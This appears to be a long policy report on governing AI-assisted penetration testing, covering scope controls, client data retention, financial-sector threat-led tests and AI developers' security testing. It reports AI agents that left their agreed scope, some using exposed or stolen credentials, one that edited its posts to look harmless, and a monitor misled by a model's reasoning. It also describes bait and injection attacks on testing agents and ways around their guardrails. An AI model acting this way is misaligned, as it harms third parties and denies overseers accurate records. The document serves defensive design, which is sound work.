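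A list of permitted systems in the agent's prompt is only an instruction. Anthropic now asks evaluators to state the scope in every prompt and to word it as an order ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim that might be false ("You do not have internet access"). The testers should also enforce the list with a firewall between the agent and the network. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) gives another reason for controls outside the model. A testing agent reads material from the systems it attacks, so whoever controls that material can try to redirect the agent to other targets, but the material can't change the firewall's rules.

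Happe and colleagues argue that designers should make it impossible for an agent to extract data or perform malicious operations without a person's explicit approval. They say this prevents honest mistakes but not deliberate misuse, since a criminal can approve anything. Approval therefore suits a testing firm, which is mainly worried about mistakes. Approving every command is harder when an agent runs many at once, as ARTEMIS did with up to eight sub-agents. A workable rule would let the agent scan and read freely within scope, but require a named person's approval before it exploits a flaw, uses a password it has found, changes a setting or copies data out.

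**Speed.** Lin and colleagues warn that scanning a large network can disrupt important services much as a deliberate attempt to overload them would. OpenAI's agents did this to their own company's server. The rules of engagement can cap how many requests the agent sends to each machine, with a lower cap for old or fragile equipment.

**Captured credentials.** A professional who finds a password will usually ask whose account it opens before trying it. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. An agent should be able to record a credential but try it only on listed systems and only after approval. Even a password found on the client's own network may open an account at a cloud provider, and the client can't always consent on the provider's behalf.

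**Third parties.** Public code sites, software registries and strangers' inboxes also belong to other people. A contract for an agent needs to say that it can't publish a malicious package or invent identities to deceive a volunteer, though a contract with human testers may not need to. By default, Anthropic's cyber evaluations allow no outside connection except to the model. The equivalent for a client test would be to allow connections only to the model and the listed targets.

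In the ARTEMIS trial, a researcher followed the agents' actions and could end the session, while an IT employee monitored the network. The university's disclosure policy also gave testers legal protection and banned excessively disruptive or destructive actions. At the study's rate of $60 an hour for a professional, one full-time observer would raise the cost of the cheaper ARTEMIS set-up from $18 to $78 an hour, more than a human tester would cost. Having the observer watch several agents at once would spread the expense but leave less time to judge each action.

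The second observer matters because an agent's own account of its work can mislead. When Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. A person watching network traffic would have seen connections to outside systems, whatever the model wrote.

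OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation after the June alert but decided not to. The rules should therefore say what triggers a stop, such as any connection outside the list, and who may restart the test. Anthropic's live monitor blocks the offending action, ends the run and alerts a person. In a client test, stopping the test must also end every sub-agent and cancel the accounts they were using.

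Testers should keep the logs somewhere the agent can't change them, because one of AISI's agents edited its earlier posts to look harmless after a member of the public challenged its code. The logs should include the prompts, model versions, commands, network traffic and approvals. An incomplete record can cause a lot of work. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and it later scanned about 481 million to look for further cases.

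### Legal authority, liability and insurance

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that users exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. A precise scope therefore protects the tester as well as the client. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but private companies can still sue. To sue under the Act, a victim usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

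Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is an offence only if the person knows it is unauthorised. The more serious offence of impairing a computer covers people who are reckless about the damage, but they must still know that their act is unauthorised. For that offence, causing an act counts as doing it, so a tester couldn't avoid liability merely because an agent ran the commands.

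Congress and Parliament wrote these laws long before anyone could delegate an attack to software that chooses its own targets, and it is unsettled how courts would apply them to agents. A tester whose agent unexpectedly enters a stranger's server probably lacks the intent or knowledge that the main offences require. A tester who sees the intrusion in the log and lets the agent continue is in a much worse position. Victims could also sue for negligence, which depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. After the disclosures of 2026, a testing firm would find it hard to argue that an agent leaving the agreed scope was unforeseeable.

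Happe and colleagues describe how responsibility spreads across the person running the agent, the firm that built the scaffold and the company that trained the model. The US Act narrows this somewhat by barring lawsuits under the Act for negligent software design, though victims may have other claims against the makers. For a client, the simplest contract makes the testing firm answerable for everything its agent does, as it would be for an employee, and leaves the firm to recover costs from its suppliers. The firm should also ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers an agent's actions outside the agreed scope, because a policy written for human testers might leave this unclear.

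### What the controls cost

Real attackers don't ask for approval or respect a supplier's boundaries, so most of these controls make the agent a less accurate imitation of one. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and now requires staff to justify it each time. The losses differ from one control to another, and testers can make up for some of them:

| Control | What the test loses | Possible remedy |
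|---|---|---|
| Target list enforced by a firewall | Routes through suppliers, staff's own devices and other outside systems | Separate tests with those owners' consent |
| Approval before risky actions | An attacker's speed | Approve one route in advance, then time the agent on it |
| Rate limits | Noisy, large-scale scanning | Run at full speed on a copy of the network |
| No open internet | The chance to look things up or download tools | Supply documents and tools beforehand |
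| An observer in the IT department | Some of the secrecy | Tell one person who doesn't handle alerts |

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions has the least effect when the test is meant to find out whether an attack route exists. In AISI's trial on its own research platform, a researcher who approved each of an agent's actions found the same five-step attack as an agent working alone. But approval can spoil a test of whether defenders respond in time. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to reach the files it wants, and the company's analysts take 30 minutes to look at an alert. If the agent also waits ten minutes for each of two approvals, it needs 40 minutes, so the analysts could pass the test even though they would be too late to stop a real attack without those waits.

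In the earlier example, a company had a 60% chance of having a usable route. If the controls cut the strong team's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the chance that the company has a usable route despite a clean report rises from 23% to 31%. That is still much lower than the 51% left by the testers with weak tools. On these invented figures, a supervised agent is worth having even if the rules make it less effective.

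The loss is larger if the attacker's best route runs through a supplier that refuses to take part, so the report should name the routes the rules excluded.

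## Client secrets inside an AI-assisted test

A firewall can keep a testing agent off systems the client doesn't own, but the agent still has to send what it finds to a model, which usually runs on another company's computers. An AI-assisted test can therefore leave copies of the client's secrets in places a test without AI would not.

### The data in a two-week test

Suppose a firm spends two weeks testing a company's network with an agent much like ARTEMIS. The scaffold runs on the firm's machine, and the model runs on its developer's servers. On the first day the client hands over a network diagram, a staff username and password, and the source code of one internal program. The scaffold puts whatever the agent needs into a prompt and sends it to the model.

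Once the agent starts scanning, the scaffold runs each command the model generates and sends the output back in the next prompt. If the agent opens a customer database to prove it has access, that output includes the customers' names and addresses. Models don't retain earlier requests, so scaffolds usually resend the conversation each time. A password that turns up in the 100th request can appear in every later one until the scaffold shortens or clears the history.

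The scaffold also keeps its own copies of client data. T Y and Nath point out that persistent memory, searchable document stores and links to outside tools all add places where an outsider could interfere with an agent. Client data can also collect in each of them. Memory that carries over between jobs may improve an agent, but it also makes one client's weaknesses available during the next client's test.

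By the end, the firm has a report that lists the client's weaknesses and how to exploit them, most of them still unfixed. Several parties may hold parts of this material:

| Who | What they may hold |
|---|---|
| Testing firm | Everything, including logs, agent memory and the report |
| Model provider | Every prompt and answer during processing, and stored copies for as long as its terms allow |
| Cloud host | The same, if the firm reaches the model through a cloud service |
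| Suppliers of connected tools | Whatever the agent sends them |

Two firms that use Claude may be sending client data to different companies. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is the data processor when customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, while Anthropic is the processor when they use it through Microsoft's Foundry.

### What the providers keep

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains its models on data from these business interfaces without the customer's permission. But the customer is the testing firm, which could give that permission without the client's knowledge unless the contract forbids it.

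The rules on storage are more complicated. By late November 2026 they were roughly as follows:

| Models | Default storage | How a firm can reduce it | What the provider may still keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, with OpenAI's approval | Some uploaded files and saved conversations |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, with extra monitoring | The type and severity of safety alerts |
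| Anthropic, most models | 30 days on the standard setting | Zero retention, with Anthropic's approval | Flagged sessions for up to two years |
| Anthropic, Fable | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some customers' internal applications | Flagged sessions for up to two years |
| Anthropic, Mythos | At least 30 days | Zero retention only if Anthropic expressly authorises it | Flagged sessions for up to two years |

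Zero retention means that the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after responding. It still has to process them, so client secrets reach its systems but stay there for less time. A firm can lose this protection by accident, because some features store data regardless. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, even under zero retention. A tester might not realise that the client's source code will be stored if it is uploaded as a file instead of pasted into the prompt.

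The exception for flagged sessions matters more to testers than to most customers, because Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of an attack and a penetration test produces many of them. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety filters even under zero retention. If a client takes three months to fix its weaknesses, Anthropic would delete a log with a 30-day limit before the repairs were finished, but it could still hold a flagged session well over a year after them. The passwords would be useless by then, but the layout of the network might not have changed much.

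The strongest models come with the strictest conditions. A July version of the rules for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program required firms to turn on data retention and suggested that those with zero retention elsewhere use a separate workspace. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include zero retention.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day data retention remained the default in November, and the temporary exemption covered only Fable. That is a narrower change than the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests. The article reported that Anthropic changed course in September, after businesses objected. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

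### Monitoring exposes the client

Providers want these records because some attacks don't show up in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a spying campaign that is recognisable only across many requests. The operators of GTG-1002 relied on this when they split up their attack. A provider that can look back over a month of activity has a better chance of catching a similar group, so it has less reason to withhold a strong model.

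The record of a legitimate test is also a step-by-step account of how to break into the client. Anthropic says its staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records each access. To decide whether a flagged attack was authorised, a reviewer may have to read about the client's weaknesses.

In August OpenAI proposed a way around this called Private Safety Processing, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays in storage the customer controls, where automated systems check it for patterns across requests. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer sees the details. Firms that want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero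 retention have to set this up.

This is an improvement for the client, but it depends on OpenAI's systems working as described. It also leaves the testing firm in charge of the stored data. If OpenAI blocks the firm by mistake, the firm can appeal by sharing the relevant records, which would probably include the client's secrets.

### When the client is an AI developer

A model provider has no particular interest in most companies' secrets, but an AI developer's testers might use a model made by the developer's closest competitor. Their prompts could describe the servers that hold the developer's weights, and an agent reading source code could come across training methods, some short enough to remember.

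A ban on training keeps this material out of the rival's next model, but a reviewer could still read and understand a flagged session. Deliberate misuse seems unlikely, since it would expose the rival to lawsuits and drive away customers. Theft from the rival is a more realistic worry, because a provider that stores thousands of security tests is an attractive target for a state intelligence service. A spy among its staff could be as useful as a break-in.

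The developer has four main options. The storage terms and the test results behind the "strength" column are documented. The rest of the comparison is reasoning and doesn't describe any particular developer's practice.

| Option | Secrecy | Strength | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model under contract | Weakest, though zero retention and extra monitoring controls help | Highest, if the rival leads and the testers have access to its restricted models | Good for attackers with stolen or restricted models |
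| The developer's own model | Good, since prompts can stay in-house | Depends on the model's hacking ability | Good for a thief who already has that model |
| Open-weight model on the testers' machines | Good, since no outside provider sees the prompts | A few months behind the best closed models | Closest to the criminals seen using ARTEX |
| No AI | Best, though the testers still hold the findings | Lowest | Good only for attackers who work by hand |

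Using the developer's own model for the test has some less obvious drawbacks. Testers would need a version with fewer safeguards, and giving that to an outside firm creates a new way for the model to leak. The testers' prompts would also appear in the company's usage records, so security staff who aren't supposed to know about the exercise might notice it. And if engineers used the same model to write or check the code, it could miss the same flaws again during the test.

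The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much secrecy could reduce what testers find. If 60% of companies have a usable route and testers with a rival's restricted model find 80% of the existing routes, they miss one at 12% of companies. Testers with an open-weight model who find 65% would miss one at 21%. If a leak through the rival did as much harm as a missed route, the rival's model would be the better choice unless the chance of a leak was above about 9%.

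That comparison is reasonable for an ordinary part of the network, where the company can fix a weakness after it leaks. But the company can't take back a leaked training method, so one leak could do far more damage than missing an attack route, and even a 1% chance of a leak might be too high.

The developer can also divide the work between two models. Testers could use the rival's model on internet-facing systems and copies of widely sold software, where the prompts reveal little that is unique to the company. They could use an open-weight model on the training code and the servers around the weights. Testers would then have the weaker model for the most valuable systems, but the developer could partly compensate by giving them more time and full access to the code.

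As another precaution, the scaffold can replace passwords, company names and machine names with placeholders before a prompt leaves the firm, and restore the real values when it runs a command. The provider then never receives the passwords, but it still sees the weakness and might guess the company from other details.

### When someone attacks the testing agent

Client secrets can also leak to an outsider with no contract, if that person controls a target system and plants material there for the agent to find.

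*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 popular open-source testing agents. The researchers found that planted instructions, the best-known form of this attack, mostly fail because current models recognise them. Bait worked much better. When the researchers put material that looked useful to an attacker on a target, the agents fetched it and ran it on their own systems, which gave the researchers a foothold there.

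This succeeded in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%) across ten of the agents and six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the other four runs, the model refused to start the penetration test. The researchers had rebuilt the agents' instructions and tools in a common test set-up, and every run had a single target with bait on it. On a network of 8,000 machines, an agent might never come across the bait, so the figure applies only to agents that do.

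The foothold often led further:

| What the researchers could do | Agents affected, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Reach access keys or records of other tests | 11 |
| Get past the agent's isolation in some form | 10 |
| Run programs on the tester's own computer | 8 |

The most important result for clients was that, in one agent, a single shared key gave access to every user's past sessions, including their targets and any credentials they had typed in. An intruder in one client's network could therefore have stolen the findings from other clients' tests. ARTEMIS resisted attack better than most of the agents. The researchers could reach its model access keys but found no reliable way onto the tester's computer.

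Seven of the agents had rules to keep them away from forbidden targets or dangerous commands, and the researchers got around the rules in all seven. The rules checked the model's requests, but the researchers were already giving commands to the machine directly. This is another reason to enforce the list of permitted systems with a firewall that the agent's machine can't change.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker will eventually take over the part of the agent that interacts with the target. They recommend keeping no secrets there, giving that part as few privileges as possible, and storing keys and past findings on a separate system that it can't alter. Firms should also wipe the machine it runs on between clients. These measures mainly protect the firm's other clients, since that machine still has to handle data from the current test.

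Most of the researchers work for Cracken, which has released a free decoy tool based on the technique. Companies might reasonably use such decoys against AI-driven intruders, but they should warn their own testers.

### What the contract should cover

OpenAI's partner programme has no fixed set of safeguards, so much of the protection for client secrets depends on the contract. General rules to build on include NIST's on protecting and destroying test data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm that handles personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation before passing it to another processor, such as a model provider. The following points are inferences from these rules and the providers' terms.

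The firm should tell the client which model, provider, cloud service and access programme, if any, it uses, since each can change who holds the data. The client should agree separately to having a system's source code sent to a third party, because permission to attack the system doesn't cover that. The client may also want to exclude some material.

**Deletion.** The firm should give a deletion date for every copy of a client's secrets, including any in the agent's memory. Transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agents remain until someone deletes them. For organisations that use its compliance interface, Anthropic stores transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years by default. The contract should say that the firm can't promise to delete a session the provider has flagged.

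Storing data in a country doesn't guarantee that the model runs there. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, including the UK, but guarantees processing in the same region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British client that wants its secrets to stay in the UK would need another option, such as a model on the firm's own machines.

**Alerts and appeals.** OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer whose traffic looks too suspicious, which could stop a test halfway through. The contract should require the firm to tell the client about any alert and to ask before sharing records to support an appeal. The two sides can also agree on a fallback model in advance.

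Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026 and relaxed it for some customers within three months. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models after written notice. A firm that signed a contract in May for a July test could therefore have promised more secrecy than its provider still offered. Firms should check the terms again just before a test begins.

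## Adding AI-enabled attacks to the financial sector's threat-led tests

In most industries, nobody outside the client and the testing firm checks whether a test resembled a real attack. For large European banks, a public authority follows each threat-led test and has to approve the scenarios and the plan before the attack starts. Finance has the most developed rules for making tests imitate real attackers, so it is a good place to see how testers could add AI.

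The method for threat-led tests comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks. Its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes the method step by step (TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, legally requires important institutions to run such tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which were written to mirror TIBER-EU. Neither the framework nor the delegated regulation mentions AI.

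### From notification to attestation

The duty covers banks that regulators class as systemically important, the central institutions that settle and record trades, and the largest payment companies, trading venues and insurers. A payment company, for example, qualifies if it handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the past two years. Authorities can exempt an institution if its size and risks don't justify a test, and they can add others. Under TIBER-EU, institutions normally run one test every three years. DORA sets the same interval but lets the supervisor shorten or lengthen it.

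| Stage | Main result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | An approved scope, and contracts with testers and an intelligence provider | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | A report on likely attackers, with at least three scenarios | About 4–6 weeks |
| Test planning | A plan of the attacks, their limits and any help for the testers | 2–3 weeks |
| Live attack | Attempts to reach each agreed objective | At least 12 weeks |
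| Joint review | Reports from both sides and a replay of the attack | Up to 10 weeks |
| Closure | A summary and a repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after the authority has assessed the reports |

A test that takes all of this time lasts more than 14 months, so the strongest available AI model can easily change before it ends.

**Preparation.** The bank appoints a small control team to run the test and keeps the test secret from its security staff, known as the blue team. The control team lists the bank's critical functions, such as payments, and the systems behind them. For each system it sets at least one objective, called a flag. It also hires an outside intelligence provider and a red team. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. The regulation sets no requirements for the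 testers' tools, so a team without an AI agent could meet every condition.

The threat intelligence provider studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that people could mistake for the bank's own, and useful details that employees have posted online. It also profiles the attackers most likely to target the bank, and its report must cover technological trends. The provider uses this material to propose scenarios, which must include loss of service, data tampering and data theft. The head of the control team chooses at least three, with advice from the provider, the testers and the authority's test manager.

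In the live attack phase, the testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report progress every week. If a route fails, they can improvise, but the control team and the test manager must agree to any changes to the approved plan. If the blue team detects the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and the blue team can carry on together, for example with the testers resuming after each detection.

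The ECB allows the control team to give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as a staff account or information about an internal system, to make up for the limits on their time and methods. The control team shouldn't hand over the flag itself or switch off a security control, and the testers' report must list every leg-up.

Leg-ups can hide the effect of weak tools. Suppose testers without an AI agent spend four weeks failing to get into the network, and the control team then gives them an account as a leg-up. The report will show that the outer defences held, although an attacker with an agent might have got through. Before granting a leg-up, the control team could have an agent try the same barrier and record the result.

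**Joint review.** The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the blue team then writes its own account of what it detected. The two sides replay the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time and resources. They also hold a joint exercise called purple teaming, which can cover anything the live phase left out. Testers who worked by hand could use it to rerun their attack at the speed of an AI agent. This would show whether the bank's alerts and automatic defences keep up, but not whether staff would notice an unexpected attack.

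Once the authority has approved the summary and the repair plan, it issues an attestation, which lets authorities in other countries recognise the test. The attestation records details such as the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the live phase and whether the bank used its own staff as testers, but it doesn't certify that the bank passed. It doesn't have to list the testers' tools, so an authority that sees only the attestation can't tell whether they used AI. The summary might reveal this, because it must list the techniques they used.

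The UK's equivalent is CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, four years before the first version of TIBER-EU. It also uses intelligence about likely attackers to guide tests of live systems. The main difference is that DORA legally requires defined categories of institution to run tests at a set interval, while British supervisors select the firms that take part in CBEST.

### What regulators said about AI in 2026

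Financial regulators treated AI-enabled attacks as urgent in mid-2026, but said little about how to test for them. On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that current AI models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost. If that is right, even skilled testers can't match the threat these authorities describe without using such models. The statement doesn't mention CBEST or penetration tests and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), adds no new regulatory requirements.

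The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a warning about frontier AI models on 7 July. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. It wanted authorities to account for the risks from advanced AI in their supervision. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the EU's financial supervisory authorities were also working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of firms.

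On the same day, Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of the eurozone's most important banks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, gave them until 31 October to submit a plan for strengthening their defences. In the short term, she wanted them to focus on repairing flaws faster, improving monitoring and checking their suppliers. To free up staff, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk by five months.

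Buch also suggested exercises that cover "high-speed, high-volume attack scenarios", widespread break-ins through zero-days, and disruption at suppliers. The letter doesn't mention threat-led tests, so a bank could follow this suggestion by holding a tabletop exercise, without anyone attacking its live systems. A threat-led test would be better evidence of whether the bank's staff can respond in time.

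### Three ways to add AI under the existing rules

Banks can add AI to these tests without waiting for new rules, through the intelligence report, an optional forward-looking scenario, or the testers' own tools.

An intelligence provider can describe AI as one of a known attacker's methods, drawing on cases such as the attacker who used AI agents against three South Korean banks. This gives the testers something specific to copy, and the bank's managers will find it hard to dismiss an attack that has already happened elsewhere.

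Its weakness is that a method gets into the report only after somebody has caught an attacker using it and reported it. The attack framework ARTEX came out in July 2026, and the FBI issued its warning on 13 November. If a bank's intelligence provider had finished its report in mid-October, the testers would have planned for three weeks and attacked from early November until late January. The provider stays available during the live phase, so the control team could have asked for an update and changed the plan with the test manager's approval. If nobody had asked, the next regular test would have been about three years away.

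The delay is probably longest for state services, whose attacks seldom become public. A bank that copies only observed methods in its tests is therefore mostly preparing for attackers who have been detected.

A forward-looking scenario avoids this delay. The European Commission allows one of the chosen scenarios to be based on "a forward-looking and potentially fictive threat" if it helps anticipate how threats will develop. TIBER-EU calls this scenario-X and lets it include methods that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. An AI-enabled attack fits both descriptions. For example, the scenario could give a criminal gang an open-weight equivalent of OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which attackers might have by mid-2027.

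But scenario-X is optional, and a bank can have only one, so it would have to choose between AI and any other future threat it might want to try. A bank may choose more than three scenarios, so it could add the AI one as a fourth, though the testers would then have less time for each. It can also turn an ordinary scenario into scenario-X during the live phase if the testers, the control team and the test manager agree. That would be useful if a much stronger model came out during the test.

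A hypothetical attacker is easier to dismiss as unrealistic than a real one, so the report should state which model the attacker has, who is likely to get it, and by when. Readers can check these assumptions later.

The testers' own tools affect every scenario. The regulation requires the test plan to list the techniques the testers may and may not use, and any other resources they need. That list could include the model and scaffold.

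The testers' tools should match those of the attacker in each scenario. If testers playing a gang that uses a cheap open-weight model use a restricted model instead, they may find a route the gang would have missed. The bank should still close that route, but the test report shouldn't present it as one the gang would have found.

Some existing rules suit agents well. The regulation requires kill switches tied to the test's scope and dates, and external testers need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. It also bans including out-of-scope systems without authorisation, which the agents did in the incidents of summer 2026.

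Access to models has been harder. Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported in July that restrictions on some of the most capable models excluded eurozone banks. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes that DORA doesn't guarantee Europe access to another party's offensive AI tool. Anthropic has since opened its vetting programme more widely, and testers can always use an open-weight model. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reports that the ECB's Frank Elderson said lacking access to Anthropic's Mythos was no excuse for slow patching. Lack of access doesn't justify testing without AI either.

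If a bank can make only one change, it should give its testers tools that match those of the attackers they imitate, because that improves every scenario. It can then use scenario-X to simulate attacks with the AI model that attackers are likely to have before the next test.

### One scenario from finding to plan

Suppose an intelligence provider reports that criminal groups are using a public scaffold and a cheap open-weight model to find neglected systems, and sometimes gain privileged access in under three hours. It also finds that the bank still runs an old supplier portal. The control team chooses a scenario in which a gang tries to stop the bank's payments and demand money. The testers' plan might look like this:

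| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal group of about ten people (OC3 on RAND's scale) that wants money |
| Tools | A named scaffold and open-weight model, with versions, on the testers' own machines |
| Function | Payments |
| Flag | A harmless marker file on the main payments server, placed with administrator rights |
| Expected route | From a neglected internet-facing system to the office network, then to the payments server |
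| Allowed | Scanning listed systems; exploiting a flaw or using a captured password once a named person approves |
| Forbidden | Stopping payments, encrypting files, or touching a supplier's systems without its consent |
| Planned leg-up | An ordinary employee's account if the testers are not inside after four weeks |
| Risk controls | A firewall that enforces the target list, a cap on traffic, and an observer who can stop the agent |
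| Measurements | Time from entry to flag, time to the first alert, and time until the blue team cuts off the attacker |

The testers should use a scaffold they have checked, since a copy of ARTEX from an unknown source could contain malware.

The agent first looks for an attack route while a person approves its risky actions. If it finds one, the control team approves that route in advance, and the agent follows it again without pauses while the blue team remains unaware of the test. The second run gives a fairer measure of speed, although the blue team may be more alert if it noticed anything the first time.

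Suppose the second run takes 2 hours 40 minutes. An analyst opens the first alert after 50 minutes, but nobody disconnects the compromised machine until four hours after the agent got in, so the blue team notices the attack but still loses the payments server. The repair plan could retire the old portal and let analysts disconnect a machine without waiting for a manager. The red and blue teams could test the new procedure during purple teaming.

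If the agent doesn't get in within four weeks, the testers use the planned leg-up and continue from inside. They should then report that this model and scaffold failed to get in during that time, which is more precise than saying that the outer defences held.

Scenario-X could keep the same target but give the attacker a restricted model. Ideally, a second team would run it without seeing the first team's notes. If that team found a new route, the stronger model would be a likely reason, though two attempts can also differ by chance.

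### What would carry over to AI developers

AI developers could adopt much of this voluntarily. The ECB states that any type or size of organisation can use TIBER-EU, in finance or elsewhere, and that national authorities can extend it to sectors such as telecommunications. A developer could keep the test secret from its defenders, hire the intelligence provider separately from the testers, and set a flag such as a marked dummy file on the server that holds the model weights. It could also log every leg-up, meaning any help given to the testers. RAND's SL3 red team is given source code and employee credentials, so a log would show which barriers the team got past without help.

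Other parts would need to change for an AI developer. A bank's scenarios have to cover loss of service, tampering and theft, but theft is the greatest threat to an AI developer. Most of its scenarios should therefore involve stealing weights or research insights, perhaps with one on tampering with a model during training. The limit of one forward-looking scenario also makes less sense for a developer that expects attacks by states, because so few of the states' methods are public. The three-year interval between tests is much too long, because it is five to nine times the recent lag between open-weight and leading models.

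The supervisor's role is the hardest part of these tests to copy for AI developers. An authority can object to a bank's choice of testers, withhold approval of a weak plan, and refuse the attestation if the bank doesn't conduct the test properly. Neither TIBER-EU nor DORA gives anyone these powers over an AI developer. A developer could invite an outside body to take on the role, but that body would have much less influence if the developer could dismiss it.

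Qualified testers are also scarce. In exceptional circumstances, the EU's rules let banks hire testers who don't meet every requirement, so the regulators evidently expected some banks to struggle to find fully qualified ones. The pool of testers qualified to test AI developers is probably smaller, because few testers have worked on the computer clusters that train large models. Pairing an experienced financial red team with engineers who know those systems would help, as long as the engineers don't also defend the company being tested.

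Secrecy between rivals is another obstacle. Financial authorities can publish a general report on threats to the sector and share anonymised lessons from tests. Many banks take part, so removing a bank's name hides the source reasonably well. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so competitors could often guess where a finding came from, and the details might reveal how a company trains its models. Developers could still share what attackers did without describing their own weaknesses. Anthropic published useful intelligence of this kind in its account of GTG-50020, the criminal operation that targeted AI companies.

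## How AI developers have their own security tested

No regulator approves an AI developer's test plan, so most of what the public knows about attacks on its systems comes from what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have described parts of their testing since 2025, but their accounts are easy to misread because both companies use "red teaming" for two different activities.

### Two meanings of red teaming

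In network security, a red team tries to break into an organisation. AI developers also use the term for people or programs that try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to explain how to build a weapon. Even if a model resists every such attempt, someone with a stolen password could still take its weights.

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a model that attacks other models. It mostly uses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* explains that GPT-Red attacked several other models over many rounds while they learned to defend themselves. When OpenAI repeated a 2025 experiment in which people had looked for weaknesses in an early GPT-5, GPT-Red did better than the people had. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says that existing red-teaming methods don't scale and presents the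 model as a way to solve that problem.

OpenAI also says that over 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. The drop is partly because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red and GPT-5 had not. GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that need a conversation with the target or use images.

These results show how models respond to hostile text, but not whether anyone could break into OpenAI. Model tests and network tests overlap where a company gives AI agents access to its own code and servers. An intruder could plant instructions for those agents to read, so a network red team would have good reason to try the same thing.

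Anthropic's use of "red-teaming" can mislead in the same way. In October 2026 it reported meeting its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming". It had compared an automated system with people who entered its bounty programmes for getting past the filters that block help with biological weapons. The test covered eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks or months. The result is impressive but has no bearing on the security of Anthropic's network. The company's Frontier Red Team studies what AI models mean for national security, so it isn't a network red team either.

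### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic's fullest account of simulated attacks on its own systems is in its May 2025 report introducing ASL-3, its protection standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said it regularly uses outside penetration testers and red teams to simulate attacks on the protections around its model weights. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. It planned to bring in outside experts more often, but the report's security chapter contained no schedule, findings, or mention of the testers' AI tools.

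In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second employee must approve access. The appendix reports no attack on any of them. The August edition also lists ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog rud.is. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten and didn't say which six.

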